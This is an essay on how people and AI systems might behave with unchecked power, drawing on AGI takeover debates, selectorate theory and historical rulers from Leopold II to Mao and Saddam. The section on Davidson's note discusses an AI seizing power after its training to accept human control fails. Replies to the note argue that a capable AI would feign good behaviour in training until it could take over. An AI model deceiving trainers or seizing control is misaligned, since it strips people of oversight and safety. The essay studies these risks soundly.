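In the online debate, an optimist guessed that 99 per cent of people have more empathy than sadism, but only 95 per cent of those who control AGI projects do. That makes the odds of finding a sadist about five times as high among those in control. The pessimist guessed about the same ratio for psychopathy and narcissism. The two therefore hardly disagree about how strongly the route to power selects for dark traits. But the pessimist assumes that 10 per cent of people have such traits to begin with, and if the fivefold odds applied to all of them, they would make up about 36 per cent of the people in charge.

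The pessimist also expects more than half of people to be cruel or narcissistic already, or to become corrupt with that much power, and more than half of the rest to ruin the future despite good intentions. Fewer than one person in four would then do well. Even if dangerous people are more likely to gain power, that alone could hardly make the odds this bad. If 1 per cent of people are dangerous, they would have to be 99 times as likely as others to reach the top to make up half of all supreme rulers. Anyone who expects most holders of such power to be dangerous has to believe either that dangerous people are common or that power makes people dangerous.

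### Human takeover and AI takeover

Selection also matters for machines. In a January 2025 Forethought note on takeovers, Tom Davidson argues that a person who used AI to take over the world might be worse than an AI that took over on its own.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average human, and expects the AI to live up to human moral standards better. He argues that evolution favoured people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and that ordinary life still often rewards such selfishness. Developers, by contrast, train AI systems to be kind and honest, and can watch them much more closely than anyone can watch a person.

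However, neither the average person nor the average AI would seize power. Davidson thinks the values of future AIs are harder to predict than those of people, so AIs could have better values on average and still include more with terrible values. An invented example shows how this can reverse the ranking. In it, everyone has a score for how good their values are, the scores follow bell curves, and only those who score below −2 would seize power.

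| | Average score | Standard deviation | Share who would seize power | Average score of those who would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AIs | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |

The average AI is better than the average person, but the AIs that seize power are worse than the people who do, because AIs vary more than people do and so more of them are very bad.

Davidson himself doubts that a line like this decides who takes over. He thinks it depends more on whether someone respects the law and other people's freedom than on what they want in the long run. An AI could want good things for everyone and still seize power because its training to accept human control had failed. In the extreme case, where seizing power was no evidence about an AI's values, the AIs that did so would still average 1. But a person who seizes power has probably shown something about his character. He may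 also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, and Davidson thinks an AI is less likely to have either motive.

Davidson adds that an AI able to take over would be too capable to make many of the disastrous mistakes a human ruler might, although the ruler could avoid them by taking an AI's advice. But like Herd, he accepts that abundance might make the ruler kinder. He also worries that if developers mostly reward AIs for finishing programming tasks and other work that a computer can score, the AIs may care more about finishing projects than about people, and one that took over might then waste much of the future. He still leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, but calls his note rough.

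Several people who replied to Forethought's note rejected its starting point. One thought the starting point was right only if it is easy to give an AI the values its designers intend, and expected heavier use of reinforcement learning to make this hard. Another argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever it wanted, because good behaviour would earn rewards until it had a chance to take over. Its good behaviour would therefore reveal little about what it wanted. A defender of the note expected Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to stay nice to a user even if it knew it had complete power over them. That may be right, but nobody could confirm it by watching Claude in conversations where it had no such power.

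Another objection was that an AI would be more likely than a human to kill everyone. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and even a vain or brutal ruler usually wants other people's love or fear. One reader answered that conquerors have spared people partly because they needed their help, and that with machines to do everything, Hitler might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity and replaced them with something he preferred. The critic replied that even this would be far better than extinction, because the survivors' world could still improve. That depends on the dictator dying or losing control, and a superintelligence might keep him alive and in power indefinitely.

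A human-like AGI would only partly fit either side of Davidson's comparison. Its designers know what people are like, so they could predict its motives within a narrower range. But unless they left out the drives behind revenge and cruelty, it would lack one of the main advantages Davidson sees in an AI.

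## How unchecked rulers have behaved

A tyrant may have been cruel before he ruled, ruling may have made him cruel, or he may be a fairly ordinary man who is terrified of losing the throne. History can help distinguish these explanations, because some rulers inherited their power, some held it securely, and one ruled two countries at once. Some political scientists prefer a fourth explanation, in which character hardly matters because neglecting most people is the easiest way to stay in office.

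### Paying the people who matter

In the theory developed by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and Siverson, every political system has a selectorate and a winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader and some chance of sharing the privileges the leader hands out. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. This coalition may be about half the voters in a two-party democracy, or a dozen officers in a military junta.

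A ruler with a million dollars and a hundred essential supporters can give each of them 10,000 dollars. If he needs five million supporters, the same money comes to 20 cents each, and he does better to build a road that everyone can use, including his opponents.

A simplified version of the model shows why rulers with small coalitions also last longer. Suppose a ruler needs W supporters out of a selectorate of S, and a rival promises to spend the whole treasury, R, on his own coalition. Each member of that coalition would get R/W. But a supporter who changes sides cannot be sure the rival will keep him. If the rival picks his coalition at random, the chance is only W/S, so changing sides is worth R/S on average. The ruler can therefore keep all W supporters loyal for about RW/S. A ruler who needs 100 people out of 10,000 spends 1 per cent of the treasury on them and keeps the rest, while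 one who needs 5,000 has to spend half.

Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, argues against Herd that insecurity makes new rulers behave better. For the first year or two, an autocrat is more likely than a democrat to lose office, because his cronies do not yet know whether he can make them rich, so he has reason to behave like a democrat. Once he has survived that period, he is safer than a democrat, and Bueno de Mesquita says he is then "liberated" to show what he is really like.

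The theory assumes that all leaders want to stay in power and, after that, to control as much money as they can. A ruler's character matters only when he decides what to do with the money he keeps. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that a few have spent it for the public good, and names Lee Kuan Yew and Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao. He thinks Mao and Castro also cared about the poor but had bad ideas about how to help them, while Mobutu in Zaire and Marcos in the Philippines just looted. A ruler who needed no supporters at all could keep the whole treasury, so we could predict very little about him from the theory without knowing what he wanted.

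### Leopold's two countries

Leopold II became king of Belgium in 1865 and personally owned the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908. Cousin_it cited him as an example when arguing against Herd, and Bueno de Mesquita treats his two reigns as close to a natural experiment.

In Belgium, King Leopold II had to work with ministers and an elected parliament. He backed a large programme of roads and railways in 1886 to reduce unemployment, and a law in 1889 that banned the employment of children under twelve. In the Congo, he needed the support only of the men he paid. The men of his police force, the Force Publique, earned low wages plus a commission on the rubber they delivered. They killed or maimed villagers who missed their quotas, and cut off hands as proof of how many supposed rebels they had killed. Bueno de Mesquita writes that as many as ten million people may have died. But nobody had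 counted the population beforehand, and estimates of that size include deaths from disease and hunger.

Leopold ruled Belgium and the Congo at the same time, which makes corruption a poor explanation. If power had corrupted his character in general, Belgians should have suffered too. Fear is no better an explanation, because the Congolese could not threaten his life or his throne. He did have money troubles at first and borrowed from the Belgian state in 1890, which fits Herd's remark that Russian nobles squeezed their serfs hardest when they faced ruin. But rubber had made Leopold very rich by about 1900, and the quotas continued while he spent the profits on monuments and property.

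Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold showed his real character in the Congo, because he inherited the limits on his power in Belgium but chose his own arrangements in Africa. *Dateline Congo*, a short popular version of the argument, says that how well a leader does the job depends on how many people he has to keep happy.

The two countries differed in several other ways. Leopold never visited the Congo, so he never had to watch what his agents did. He was a foreigner there and had promoted his plans as a "philanthropic" project (Vandersmissen, 2011, *The king's most eloquent campaigner*). The commission system rewarded violence by men he had never met. Other people were also partly responsible for his record in Belgium. Only about 137,000 of nearly six million Belgians could vote when his reign began, and parliament widened the vote in 1893 under pressure from a general strike.

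Racism is the most obvious difference, and Bueno de Mesquita tests that explanation by looking at Mobutu, who ruled the same territory from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, depended on a small coalition, and stole so much that his rule made the word "kleptocracy" famous. Bueno de Mesquita holds him responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths. So a ruler can plunder this country without despising another race. But by Bueno de Mesquita's figures, Leopold's rule killed many times more people, and racism may be part of the reason.

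Bruce Gilley, quoted on the blog Isegoria, objects that the best-known history of the Congo, Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost*, wrongly equates Leopold's private state with Western colonialism. If Gilley is right about that difference, the Congo is a better example of one man's unchecked power, because other colonial powers had governments at home that restrained their officials at least a little.

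### Famine and the vote

Cousin_it also cited India as evidence that people are safer when they share power. He said that India had regular famines under British rule, which killed many millions, and that the famines stopped as soon as it became independent in 1947.

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen studied the Bengal famine of 1943, in which about three million people died under British rule. By his figures, Bengal had only about 5 per cent less food than its recent average, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Prices had risen much faster than rural wages, so labourers could not afford the rice that was available. Sen later argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a famine. Relief costs little compared with a national budget, newspapers report the first deaths, and a government that ignores them will lose the next election.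 China's government faced no such pressure between 1959 and 1961, when tens of millions died in a famine that false harvest reports made worse.

India's history is more complicated than cousin_it suggests. India had gone more than thirty years without a major famine before the Bengal famine of 1943, which happened during the Second World War. The Indian government declared a famine in Bihar in 1967, though relief work and American wheat kept deaths far below those of 1943. Bangladesh, which was part of British India until 1947, had a severe famine in 1974 under an elected government.

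Critics have disputed both halves of Sen's argument. Peter Bowbrick, an economist, replied in 1986 that Sen had misread unreliable crop figures and that Bengal really was short of food. In *Democracy and Famine* (2011), Olivier Rubin examined Bihar and more recent crises in Malawi and Niger, and doubted that elections protect people as reliably as Sen claimed. Sen and his co-author Jean Drèze themselves calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused about as many extra deaths every eight years as China's famine had caused in total. Elections seem to protect people much better from sudden, visible disasters than from constant hunger.

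Unchecked rulers have sometimes prevented famine too. The historian Pierre-Étienne Will describes how officials of the Qing emperor fed a drought-stricken region of northern China from state granaries in 1743 and 1744. The emperor's subjects were lucky that he wanted this and had competent officials. Indian voters did not have to rely as much on their prime minister's good will, which is a strong reason to want checks even if most rulers mean well.

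### Kings whom nobody chose

Mobutu and the leaders of democratic India had to compete for office. Most European kings inherited it, so they are history's closest example of rulers who weren't selected for ambition. One commenter who looked for hereditary rulers fairly free of pressure guessed that about half had ruled well.

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) covers 339 reigns in 13 states between about 1000 and 1800. It relies mainly on the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1913 graded each monarch's intellect and the condition of the state during the reign. By his grades, the state did clearly well in 143 reigns (42 per cent) and clearly badly in 104 (31 per cent). Those proportions are not far from the commenter's guess, though Woods graded finances, territory and public order, not how kindly the monarch behaved.

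Ottinger and Voigtländer also used inbreeding, because Woods's grades alone cannot show that clever kings helped their countries. Someone who knows that Spain flourished may decide that its king was clever. Royal families married their relatives for centuries without knowing that this could harm their children's minds. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is about 6 per cent for the child of first cousins and 25 per cent for the child of a brother and sister. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece and whose earlier ancestors had often married relatives too, had a coefficient just over 25 per cent. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. Carlos III, whose coefficient was under 4 per cent, took the same throne in 1759, and Spain prospered.

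A one-standard-deviation increase in a king's inbreeding reduced his state's territory by about 5 per cent over a reign and its urban population by 4 per cent. The researchers also estimated that a king one standard deviation more able enlarged his territory by about 16 per cent, using inbreeding to isolate the part of his ability that came from chance. The results were similar when they counted only inbreeding from before the parents' generation, which the parents' own choice of partner could hardly explain. Woods's prejudices make the finding more believable. He thought that marriage within successful dynasties produced better rulers, so if anything he would have graded inbred kings too generously.

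A king's ability made almost no difference to territory or urban population where he faced substantial limits on his authority. In England, the link between the monarch's ability and the country's fortunes was strong before 1600 and disappeared afterwards, as parliament grew more powerful. The estimate for limited monarchs is less certain than the others, because there were fewer of them and inbreeding predicts the combined effect only weakly. But it suggests that a strong parliament protects a country from an incompetent king while also preventing most of the good a brilliant one could do.

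Woods deliberately left morals out of his grades for intellect, so none of this measures kindness. A king who gains territory usually takes it from another ruler, whose subjects might not consider the conqueror a good king. But more capable kings fought fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles. They also tended to improve law and order and living conditions, so their subjects probably benefited. The study does show how much harm a king like Carlos II, who was not a tyrant, could do without ill will.

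### Whether rulers get worse with time

If holding power corrupts people, a ruler should usually be worse in his twentieth year than in his second. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, tested an economic version of this idea. They compared economic growth in the five years before and after the death of each of 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths is roughly random, so a bad economy is unlikely to have caused them.

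Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed more than usual when autocrats died, especially those who had no parties or legislature to contend with. They detected no change when leaders of democracies died. Among autocrats, a leader one standard deviation better than average added about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. In China, income grew by 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year after his death. Unchecked leaders also shape institutions. In a second study, the same economists found that countries whose autocrats were assassinated between 1875 and 2004 made lasting moves towards democracy on average (Kellogg School of Management, 2008).

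Jones and Olken quote Acton and test whether growth recovered more after the death of a long-serving leader, as it should have if leaders got worse over time. It did not, either among leaders in general or among autocrats. They also cite a 1996 study by Christopher Clague and colleagues, who found that property and contract rights tended to improve the longer an autocrat stayed in power. The economist Mancur Olson had offered a possible explanation, which is that a bandit passing through takes everything, while one who plans to stay leaves the farmers enough seed to plant so that he can rob them again next year.

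These results count against the idea that rulers' economic policies steadily deteriorate, but they are much weaker evidence about character. Fifty-seven deaths are too few to reveal a small decline. Autocrats who protect property may last longer because of it, which would make long reigns look better for the economy than they are. A ruler can also become crueller every year without hurting the economy. Olson's bandit has reason to spare the farmers only because he lives off them, not because he has become kinder.

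### Fear of losing the throne

Herd claims in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* that most monarchs faced death or torture if they lost power. He exaggerates, but they did have good reason to be afraid. *Killing Kings* (Eisner, 2011) traced the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22 per cent died violently, and 15 per cent were murdered. There was about one murder for every hundred years of rule, so a king who reigned for twenty years had roughly an 18 per cent chance of being murdered. The University of Cambridge's account of the study describes murder as a quick way to gain power in that era.

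Insecure succession also hurt people outside the palace. Acharya and Lee argue in *Path Dependence in European Development* that rival relatives and foreigners fought over the throne where medieval rulers had few male heirs, and that these wars destroyed institutions that took generations to rebuild. Subjects in such places suffered even if their ruler was gentle.

Research on modern governments supports Herd up to a point. In a 2007 review, Christian Davenport reported that governments nearly always respond to protest and rebellion with repression. In 2004 Benjamin Valentino and colleagues found that regimes were far more likely to massacre civilians when they were fighting guerrillas with strong popular support. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), Sheena Greitens argues that the level of violence depends on which threat a dictator fears most. A dictator who mainly fears a coup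 sets up several rival security agencies and staffs them from a narrow group he trusts. These agencies know little about ordinary people and compete to look tough, so they use more violence than a single agency recruited from the whole population.

However, Herd does not consider that a country may be quiet, and its ruler safe, because the ruler has already jailed or killed everyone who might have protested. Emily Ritter and Courtenay Conrad made this point in 2016, and found that where governments repress people in advance, the protests that still occur do not reliably lead to more repression. A researcher who only compared threatened rulers with unthreatened ones would therefore class the most successful tyrants as unthreatened.

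Murder and death in battle both became much rarer among monarchs over the twelve centuries Eisner studied. If fear was their main reason for cruelty, they should have become gentler. Some did, including Frederick the Great of Prussia and Maria Theresa of Austria, who both abolished judicial torture in the eighteenth century. But this is only a rough test, because moral ideas, wealth and the law also changed over that time, and monarchs may have been safer partly because they gave people fewer reasons to kill them.

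Louis XIV of France, who was on Acton's list, persecuted his Protestant subjects even though his rule was secure. They had stayed loyal during the revolts of his childhood and were in no position to overthrow him. He billeted soldiers in their homes to bully them into converting, then outlawed Protestant worship in 1685, near the height of his power. Some 200,000 eventually fled the country. He seems to have believed that a Catholic king ought to do this, and being safe gave him no reason to doubt it. Leopold was equally safe from the Congolese and harmed them to get rubber. Many kings would have treated their subjects better if they had been less afraid, but removing fear would not have helped the people these two harmed.

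### Ivan, Stalin and Augustus

Ivan IV of Russia, known as Ivan the Terrible, seems at first to have been a good ruler corrupted by power. He inherited Moscow as a small child and had himself crowned tsar in 1547, aged sixteen. For about a decade he worked with capable advisers and issued a new law code. His wife died in 1560, and he suspected that she had been poisoned. In 1564 one of his commanders defected to the enemy. That winter Ivan left Moscow and refused to return until he was allowed to punish traitors as he saw fit. He then created the oprichnina, a private domain with its own armed force, whose men killed thousands of people in Novgorod in 1570.

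Ivan's rule was worst after he had escaped most of the remaining restraints, as Acton would expect. But he had also been afraid for most of his life. Noble factions fought and murdered around him when he was a boy, and when he fell dangerously ill in 1553, some nobles hesitated to swear loyalty to his infant son. Fear and growing power would both have made him worse, and no historian can separate their effects. Some of the most lurid stories come from his enemies.

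Stalin was brutal before he had much power. In 1918, as an official in the city of Tsaritsyn, he ordered suspected traitors shot with little or no trial. Lenin warned in late 1922 that Stalin had gathered enormous authority and might not use it carefully enough. By the end of 1929, Stalin had defeated all his main rivals. According to Soviet records, the secret police shot more than 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, many of them under quotas that Moscow set for each region. Greater power let him kill far more people, but he was already willing to kill for the revolution in 1918.

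Herd could answer that Stalin never felt safe, and some historians explain the killings of 1937 and 1938 as an attempt to destroy possible traitors before a war with Germany. That may be right, but Stalin had no serious rival at the time. If a man in his position can still feel threatened, a ruler's real security matters less than his ability to recognise it. Executions fell sharply after 1938, but after winning the war, when he was more powerful than ever, Stalin had several leading officials from Leningrad shot on invented charges.

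The first Roman emperor, Augustus, instead became milder after he had defeated his rivals. In 43 BC, when he was twenty and still called Octavian, he and two allies published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. The ancient historian Appian says the lists eventually included about 300 senators and 2,000 knights. Another ancient writer, Suetonius, says Octavian was reluctant at first but then more ruthless than his partners. He defeated his last rival in 31 BC and ruled for more than forty years. In that time he pardoned many former opponents and mostly left his critics alone.

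Augustus's mildness is the best support in the ancient record for Herd's belief that secure power makes people kinder. But the philosopher Seneca, in an essay on mercy for the young emperor Nero, wrote that he did not call it mercy when cruelty had merely worn itself out. Augustus also knew that senators had stabbed his great-uncle Julius Caesar to death for acting too much like a king. He took care to consult the Senate and refused to be called dictator, and his mildness may have come partly from fear.

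Rulers do not all respond to power in the same way. Power seems to have made Ivan worse, or at least freer to act on his suspicions. It gave Stalin more room to do what he was already willing to do, while Augustus behaved better once he had won. All three men had fought for power or grown up among people who did, so we cannot infer from them what an average person would do in their place.

### Good autocrats and rulers who left

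Defenders of strong rulers usually point to Lee Kuan Yew, who was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990 and left it rich, orderly and largely free of corruption. He lived modestly by the standards of such leaders and held regular elections, but he made life very hard for his opponents. His government arrested the opposition politician Chia Thye Poh in 1966 and held him without trial for more than 22 years. In China, Deng Xiaoping's reforms helped lift hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, but in 1989 he sent the army against protesters in Beijing. There is a strong case that both men did far more good than harm, but they also gravely wronged some of the people in their power.

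Famous successes also give a misleading idea of the odds. Suppose that ten of 100 autocracies grow very fast and another ten collapse, while two of 50 democracies grow very fast. A country that picks an autocrat then has only a 10 per cent chance of an economic miracle, and the same chance of ruin. But ten of the twelve miracles happened under autocrats, so a reader who studies only the miracles will conclude that autocrats are good at producing them. It is also hard to know how much credit the ruler deserves. As *Leader Value Added* points out, Jones and Olken show that leaders matter in general, but their result is little help in judging what any particular leader contributed.

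The count of bad rulers has the opposite bias, because a ruler willing to give up power tends to leave early, while one who clings to it stays until he dies. If nine rulers leave after five years each and a tenth stays for 45, the tenth accounts for half of all the years of rule. People who judge human nature by how much of history tyrants have ruled will therefore overestimate how many rulers become tyrants.

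Some rulers have given up power by choice, but that does not prove they used it well. Sulla, a Roman general, made himself dictator and had his enemies hunted down, then resigned around 79 BC and retired to the country. Julius Nyerere, the first president of Tanzania, stepped down in 1985 after more than twenty years. He lived simply and meant well, but in the 1970s his government moved millions of villagers into new settlements, many of them by force.

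Juan Carlos of Spain inherited most of Franco's powers in 1975 and gave them up within three years under a democratic constitution. That took courage, since many officers hated the idea. He may also have thought it was the only way to keep his crown, as his wife's brother, the king of Greece, had recently lost his.

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the fourth king of Bhutan, inherited an absolute monarchy in 1972, when he was sixteen, and was popular with most of his subjects. He gave up more and more of his powers, pressed for elections that many Bhutanese did not want, and abdicated in 2006 at the age of 51. As a secure hereditary ruler who chose to let others check his successors, he is close to what Herd expects of an ordinary person. But around 1990, when he had ruled for nearly twenty years, his government stripped many Nepali-speaking people in the south of their citizenship, and about 100,000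 of them fled or were forced out. Most spent the next two decades in refugee camps. The king was generous to the rest of his subjects, but he never let the refugees return.

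## What rulers are told: flattery, fear and false reports

A ruler who means well still has to find out how his subjects are living, and the people who could tell him often fear him or want something from him. Even sincere mistakes, which Creighton excused in persecutors, can last much longer when a ruler makes them, because hardly anyone dares to correct him.

Xenophon's *Hiero* is an imaginary conversation between the poet Simonides and Hiero, tyrant of Syracuse in the fifth century BC. Simonides supposes that a tyrant must enjoy hearing praise all day and never an insult. Hiero answers that he gets no pleasure from silence when he knows the silent wish him harm, or from praise he suspects is flattery. He has the same difficulty in love. A private citizen can trust a kindness because nobody forced it, but a tyrant can't, because services done out of fear "copy as closely as possible the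 ministrations of affection". Hiero adds that the people who profess the most love for a tyrant are often the ones plotting against him.

Xenophon's Hiero also says that tyrants can recognise a brave, wise or upright man as easily as anyone, but fear that he will rebel, plot or become popular. He says they get rid of such men and are left with the vicious and the servile. Simonides advises Hiero to spend his wealth on the city so that people will love him freely. Even if this is good advice, Hiero would still need a way to find out whether it had worked.

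Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine diplomat, argues in *The Prince* that a ruler can protect himself from flatterers only by showing that the truth does not offend him. But he warns that people stop respecting a ruler to whom anyone may say anything. He therefore advises a prince to choose a few wise men, let them speak freely about whatever he asks, and favour those who speak most freely. The prince should ask constantly, listen patiently, and show anger when he learns that someone has held back the truth.

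Machiavelli did not think that consulting several advisers would help a foolish prince, because each adviser would pursue his own interests and the prince could not tell which of them was right. Such a prince might be governed well if he left everything to one very prudent man, but that man would soon take the state from him.

### Cheering crowds

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave Hiero's complaint its modern name, the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they will say against him, so he knows less about his support and has more reason to feel insecure. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania as its example. In December 1989 he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled below a balcony in Bucharest, was visibly shocked when it jeered, and was dead within four days.

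The dilemma follows from simple probability. Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular, and crowds always cheer a popular ruler. If only 10 per cent of crowds would cheer an unpopular one, cheering raises the chance that he is popular to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 87 per cent. If fear would make 90 per cent of crowds cheer an unpopular ruler, cheering raises the chance only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9), or 43 per cent, so he learns almost nothing from it.

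Wintrobe concluded that greater power gives a dictator more reason to be afraid. Gehlbach and colleagues show that it doesn't always do so, because a repressive state also makes it easier to call out the security forces. In their model, a mild ruler can believe the crowds that cheer him. His opponents can believe them too, so they leave him alone. A moderately repressive ruler may gamble that the cheering is sincere and sometimes lose, as Ceauşescu did. A very repressive ruler calls out his forces whether or not he faces a threat, and stays in power without ever learning what people think of him.

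Superhuman power would be the extreme form of this last case, because its holder could keep his forces ready at no cost and would never need to know whether anyone supported him. Ceauşescu failed to learn the truth even though his life depended on it. A ruler whom nobody could remove would have no reason to seek it except concern for his subjects or curiosity.

Silence can also mislead people about one another. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) describes preference falsification, in which someone publicly supports a view he privately rejects. Each person weighs the rewards of going along against the discomfort of betraying his own beliefs. The rewards shrink as more people join the opposition, so one defection can lead to another.

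In a hypothetical court, ten courtiers all dislike the king. The first will criticise him whatever the others do. The second and third will each speak once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The king therefore hears only one critic, and his court seems almost entirely loyal. But if the second courtier becomes slightly bolder and will speak after only one other has, he joins the first, which brings in the third, then the fourth, until all ten are speaking.

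Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran very secure, and he fell sixteen months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Finding warning signs after a regime falls is much easier than knowing beforehand which quiet countries are full of people who hate their government.

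### Why honest advisers shade their reports

Subordinates may mislead a ruler even when he has never threatened anyone. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that ordinary incentive pay can be enough to cause this. As the economist Robin Hanson explains the model in *Why Yes Men*, a boss pays an employee to investigate some number. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing it with his own rough estimate.

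Suppose a governor guesses that a village has harvested 160 tonnes of grain. His inspector surveys the fields and finds 100, and the survey should get four times as much weight as the guess. If the inspector reports 100, the governor should estimate the harvest at (4 × 100 + 160)/5, or 112 tonnes. The governor pays the inspector more the closer his report comes to the guess. This encourages careful surveys as long as the inspector knows nothing about the guess, because a careful survey is then his best way of getting close to it.

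Now suppose the inspector hears a rumour that the governor expects 160, and the rumour is as good a guide to the governor's guess as the inspector's own survey. His best report is the midpoint, 130. The governor takes this for an honest survey and concludes that the harvest was (4 × 130 + 160)/5, or 136 tonnes. Asking ten inspectors would not help if they had all heard the rumour, because their reports would all shift towards 160 and seem to confirm one another.

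Prendergast argued that a firm may do better without incentive pay, because workers then have no reason to guess what the boss thinks. A ruler could likewise give his statisticians fixed salaries and secure jobs, though they might then work less hard.

Hanson objects that a boss in this position should hide his opinion, but real bosses with yes-men usually announce theirs. He suggests that they want to show dominance, or that their own bosses will think less of them if their subordinates disagree with them. The second explanation fits officials in the middle of a hierarchy, and may explain how a false number can gain support at every level on its way up. A supreme ruler has no boss to impress, so he could hide his opinions if he cared more about the answer than about agreement.

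### Grain that did not exist

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to overtake Britain's industry and reach communism before the Soviet Union. The government merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of peasants into industry and construction. Mao expected an enormous harvest, and local officials competed to report one. In September a county in Guangxi claimed to have harvested about 65 tonnes of rice from a fifteenth of a hectare. People had moved nearly ripe plants there from other fields. The government announced that year's national grain harvest as 375 million tonnes. It cut the figure to 250 million in 1959, and later official statistics put it at 200 million.

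False reports killed people because the state took its share of the reported harvest. If a village grew 100 tonnes and the state took 30 per cent, the villagers kept 70. If their leaders reported 200 tonnes, the state took 60 and left them 40. When collectors found less grain than local leaders had reported, many officials concluded that peasants were hiding it, and searched and beat them. In 1957 the state took about 48 million tonnes from a harvest of 195 million. In 1959 the harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes, but the state took about 67 million, some of which it later sold back to villages. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*, an estimated thirty million people starved.

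Ambition explains some of the difference in excess deaths between provinces. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternates. Alternates could hope for promotion to full membership, while full members had little chance of rising further. Provinces under alternates handed over more excess grain, and the leader's rank alone accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in excess deaths.

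Mao did receive accurate information. As *The Great Famine* recounts, the defence minister Peng Dehuai visited Hunan early in 1959 and concluded that officials had inflated the production figures, and Chen Yun, another senior leader, found much the same in Henan. In April Mao saw a report that about 25 million people in fifteen provinces had run out of food. He had the report sent to the leaders of those provinces, and seems to have thought the hunger was a temporary spring shortage. That month he also wrote to officials at every level, urging them to report their real harvests.

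In July Peng sent Mao a private letter criticising the Great Leap. Mao circulated it at a party meeting, denounced him and removed him from office. In the campaign against "right opportunists" that followed, the party punished more than three million people, many of them for doubting the harvest figures or the communes. Machiavelli advised rulers to let advisers know that they would be favoured for telling the truth. After Peng's fall, no sensible official would have relied on Mao's April letter. The central government did not organise systematic relief until the famine had lasted about two years.

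Better reports would not have prevented all of the famine. Li and Yang (2005) attribute 61 per cent of the fall in grain output to government policies that moved resources out of farming and took so much grain that peasants were too hungry to work well. Some historians also argue that Mao knew enough by 1959 to change course and chose to continue. He was at least responsible for much of his own ignorance, since he had punished the people who tried to inform him, and this makes it hard to excuse his decisions as honest error.

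The Soviet Union had a smaller disaster of this kind at about the same time. In 1959 Aleksei Larionov, party chief of the Ryazan region, promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat deliveries in a year. He did it by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock and buying meat from other regions. Khrushchev's government gave him its highest civilian honour. The next year deliveries collapsed, and Larionov died, reportedly by suicide. Khrushchev needed to know how many cows were left, because most of the meat was real and counting it more carefully would not have exposed Larionov.

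### Saddam Hussein before the invasion

American forces captured the records of Saddam Hussein's government in 2003, including recordings of his meetings. In 2006 Kevin Woods and colleagues published a study for the American military based on these records and on interviews with senior Iraqi prisoners. They found that Saddam had not expected the United States to try to overthrow him. He thought France and Russia would prevent a war to protect their business interests in Iraq, and he thought the Americans could not bear heavy casualties. He later told an FBI interrogator that he had expected a few days of bombing, as in 1998.

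Saddam Hussein feared a coup or an uprising more than an American invasion, and prepared for those instead. He kept his best troops out of Baghdad and left bridges intact because he might need them to move soldiers against rebels. On 30 March 2003, ten days into the war, his secretary told the foreign minister to inform France and Russia that Iraq was winning and would accept only an unconditional American withdrawal. American tanks were then about a hundred miles from Baghdad, which fell on 9 April.

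Officials had good reason not to correct him. One of Saddam's ministers told the researchers about a meeting in 1982, when the war with Iran was going badly and Saddam asked for frank advice. The health minister suggested that he step down temporarily to make peace easier. Saddam had him taken away, and the next day his wife received his body in pieces. The other ministers then agreed unanimously that Saddam should stay. The government said it had executed the man for importing a deadly medicine, so the story may have been embellished as it was retold. But the people who repeated it evidently found it believable, and that would have been enough to keep them quiet. Officials in the weapons industry reported progress on projects that were not advancing.

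Fear doesn't fully explain Saddam's mistakes. Many of the witnesses were prisoners who had reason to blame him for everything, and some of his guesses were reasonable. American forces, for example, had stopped well short of Baghdad in 1991. Steve Coll, an American journalist who drew on the recordings for *The Achilles Trap* (2024), argues that Saddam thought the CIA knew almost everything. He assumed it knew he no longer had chemical or biological weapons, so he thought the accusations that he had them were a pretext. Frank advisers could have told him what was happening to his army, but they might have been as wrong as he was about what the Americans believed.

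### Would a superintelligent adviser tell the truth?

Herd expects a loyal superintelligence to solve this problem. He argues that a machine able to invent new strategies must be very good at separating truth from imagination, so it is unlikely to flatter anyone by accident. A ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it. Herd thinks this would restrain the ruler, who would remember telling the machine to soften its answers, whereas people usually deceive themselves without noticing. Cousin_it expects rulers to want a yes-man anyway, and fears that such a machine would let a ruler drift into a world of his own, where other people seem less important or less real.

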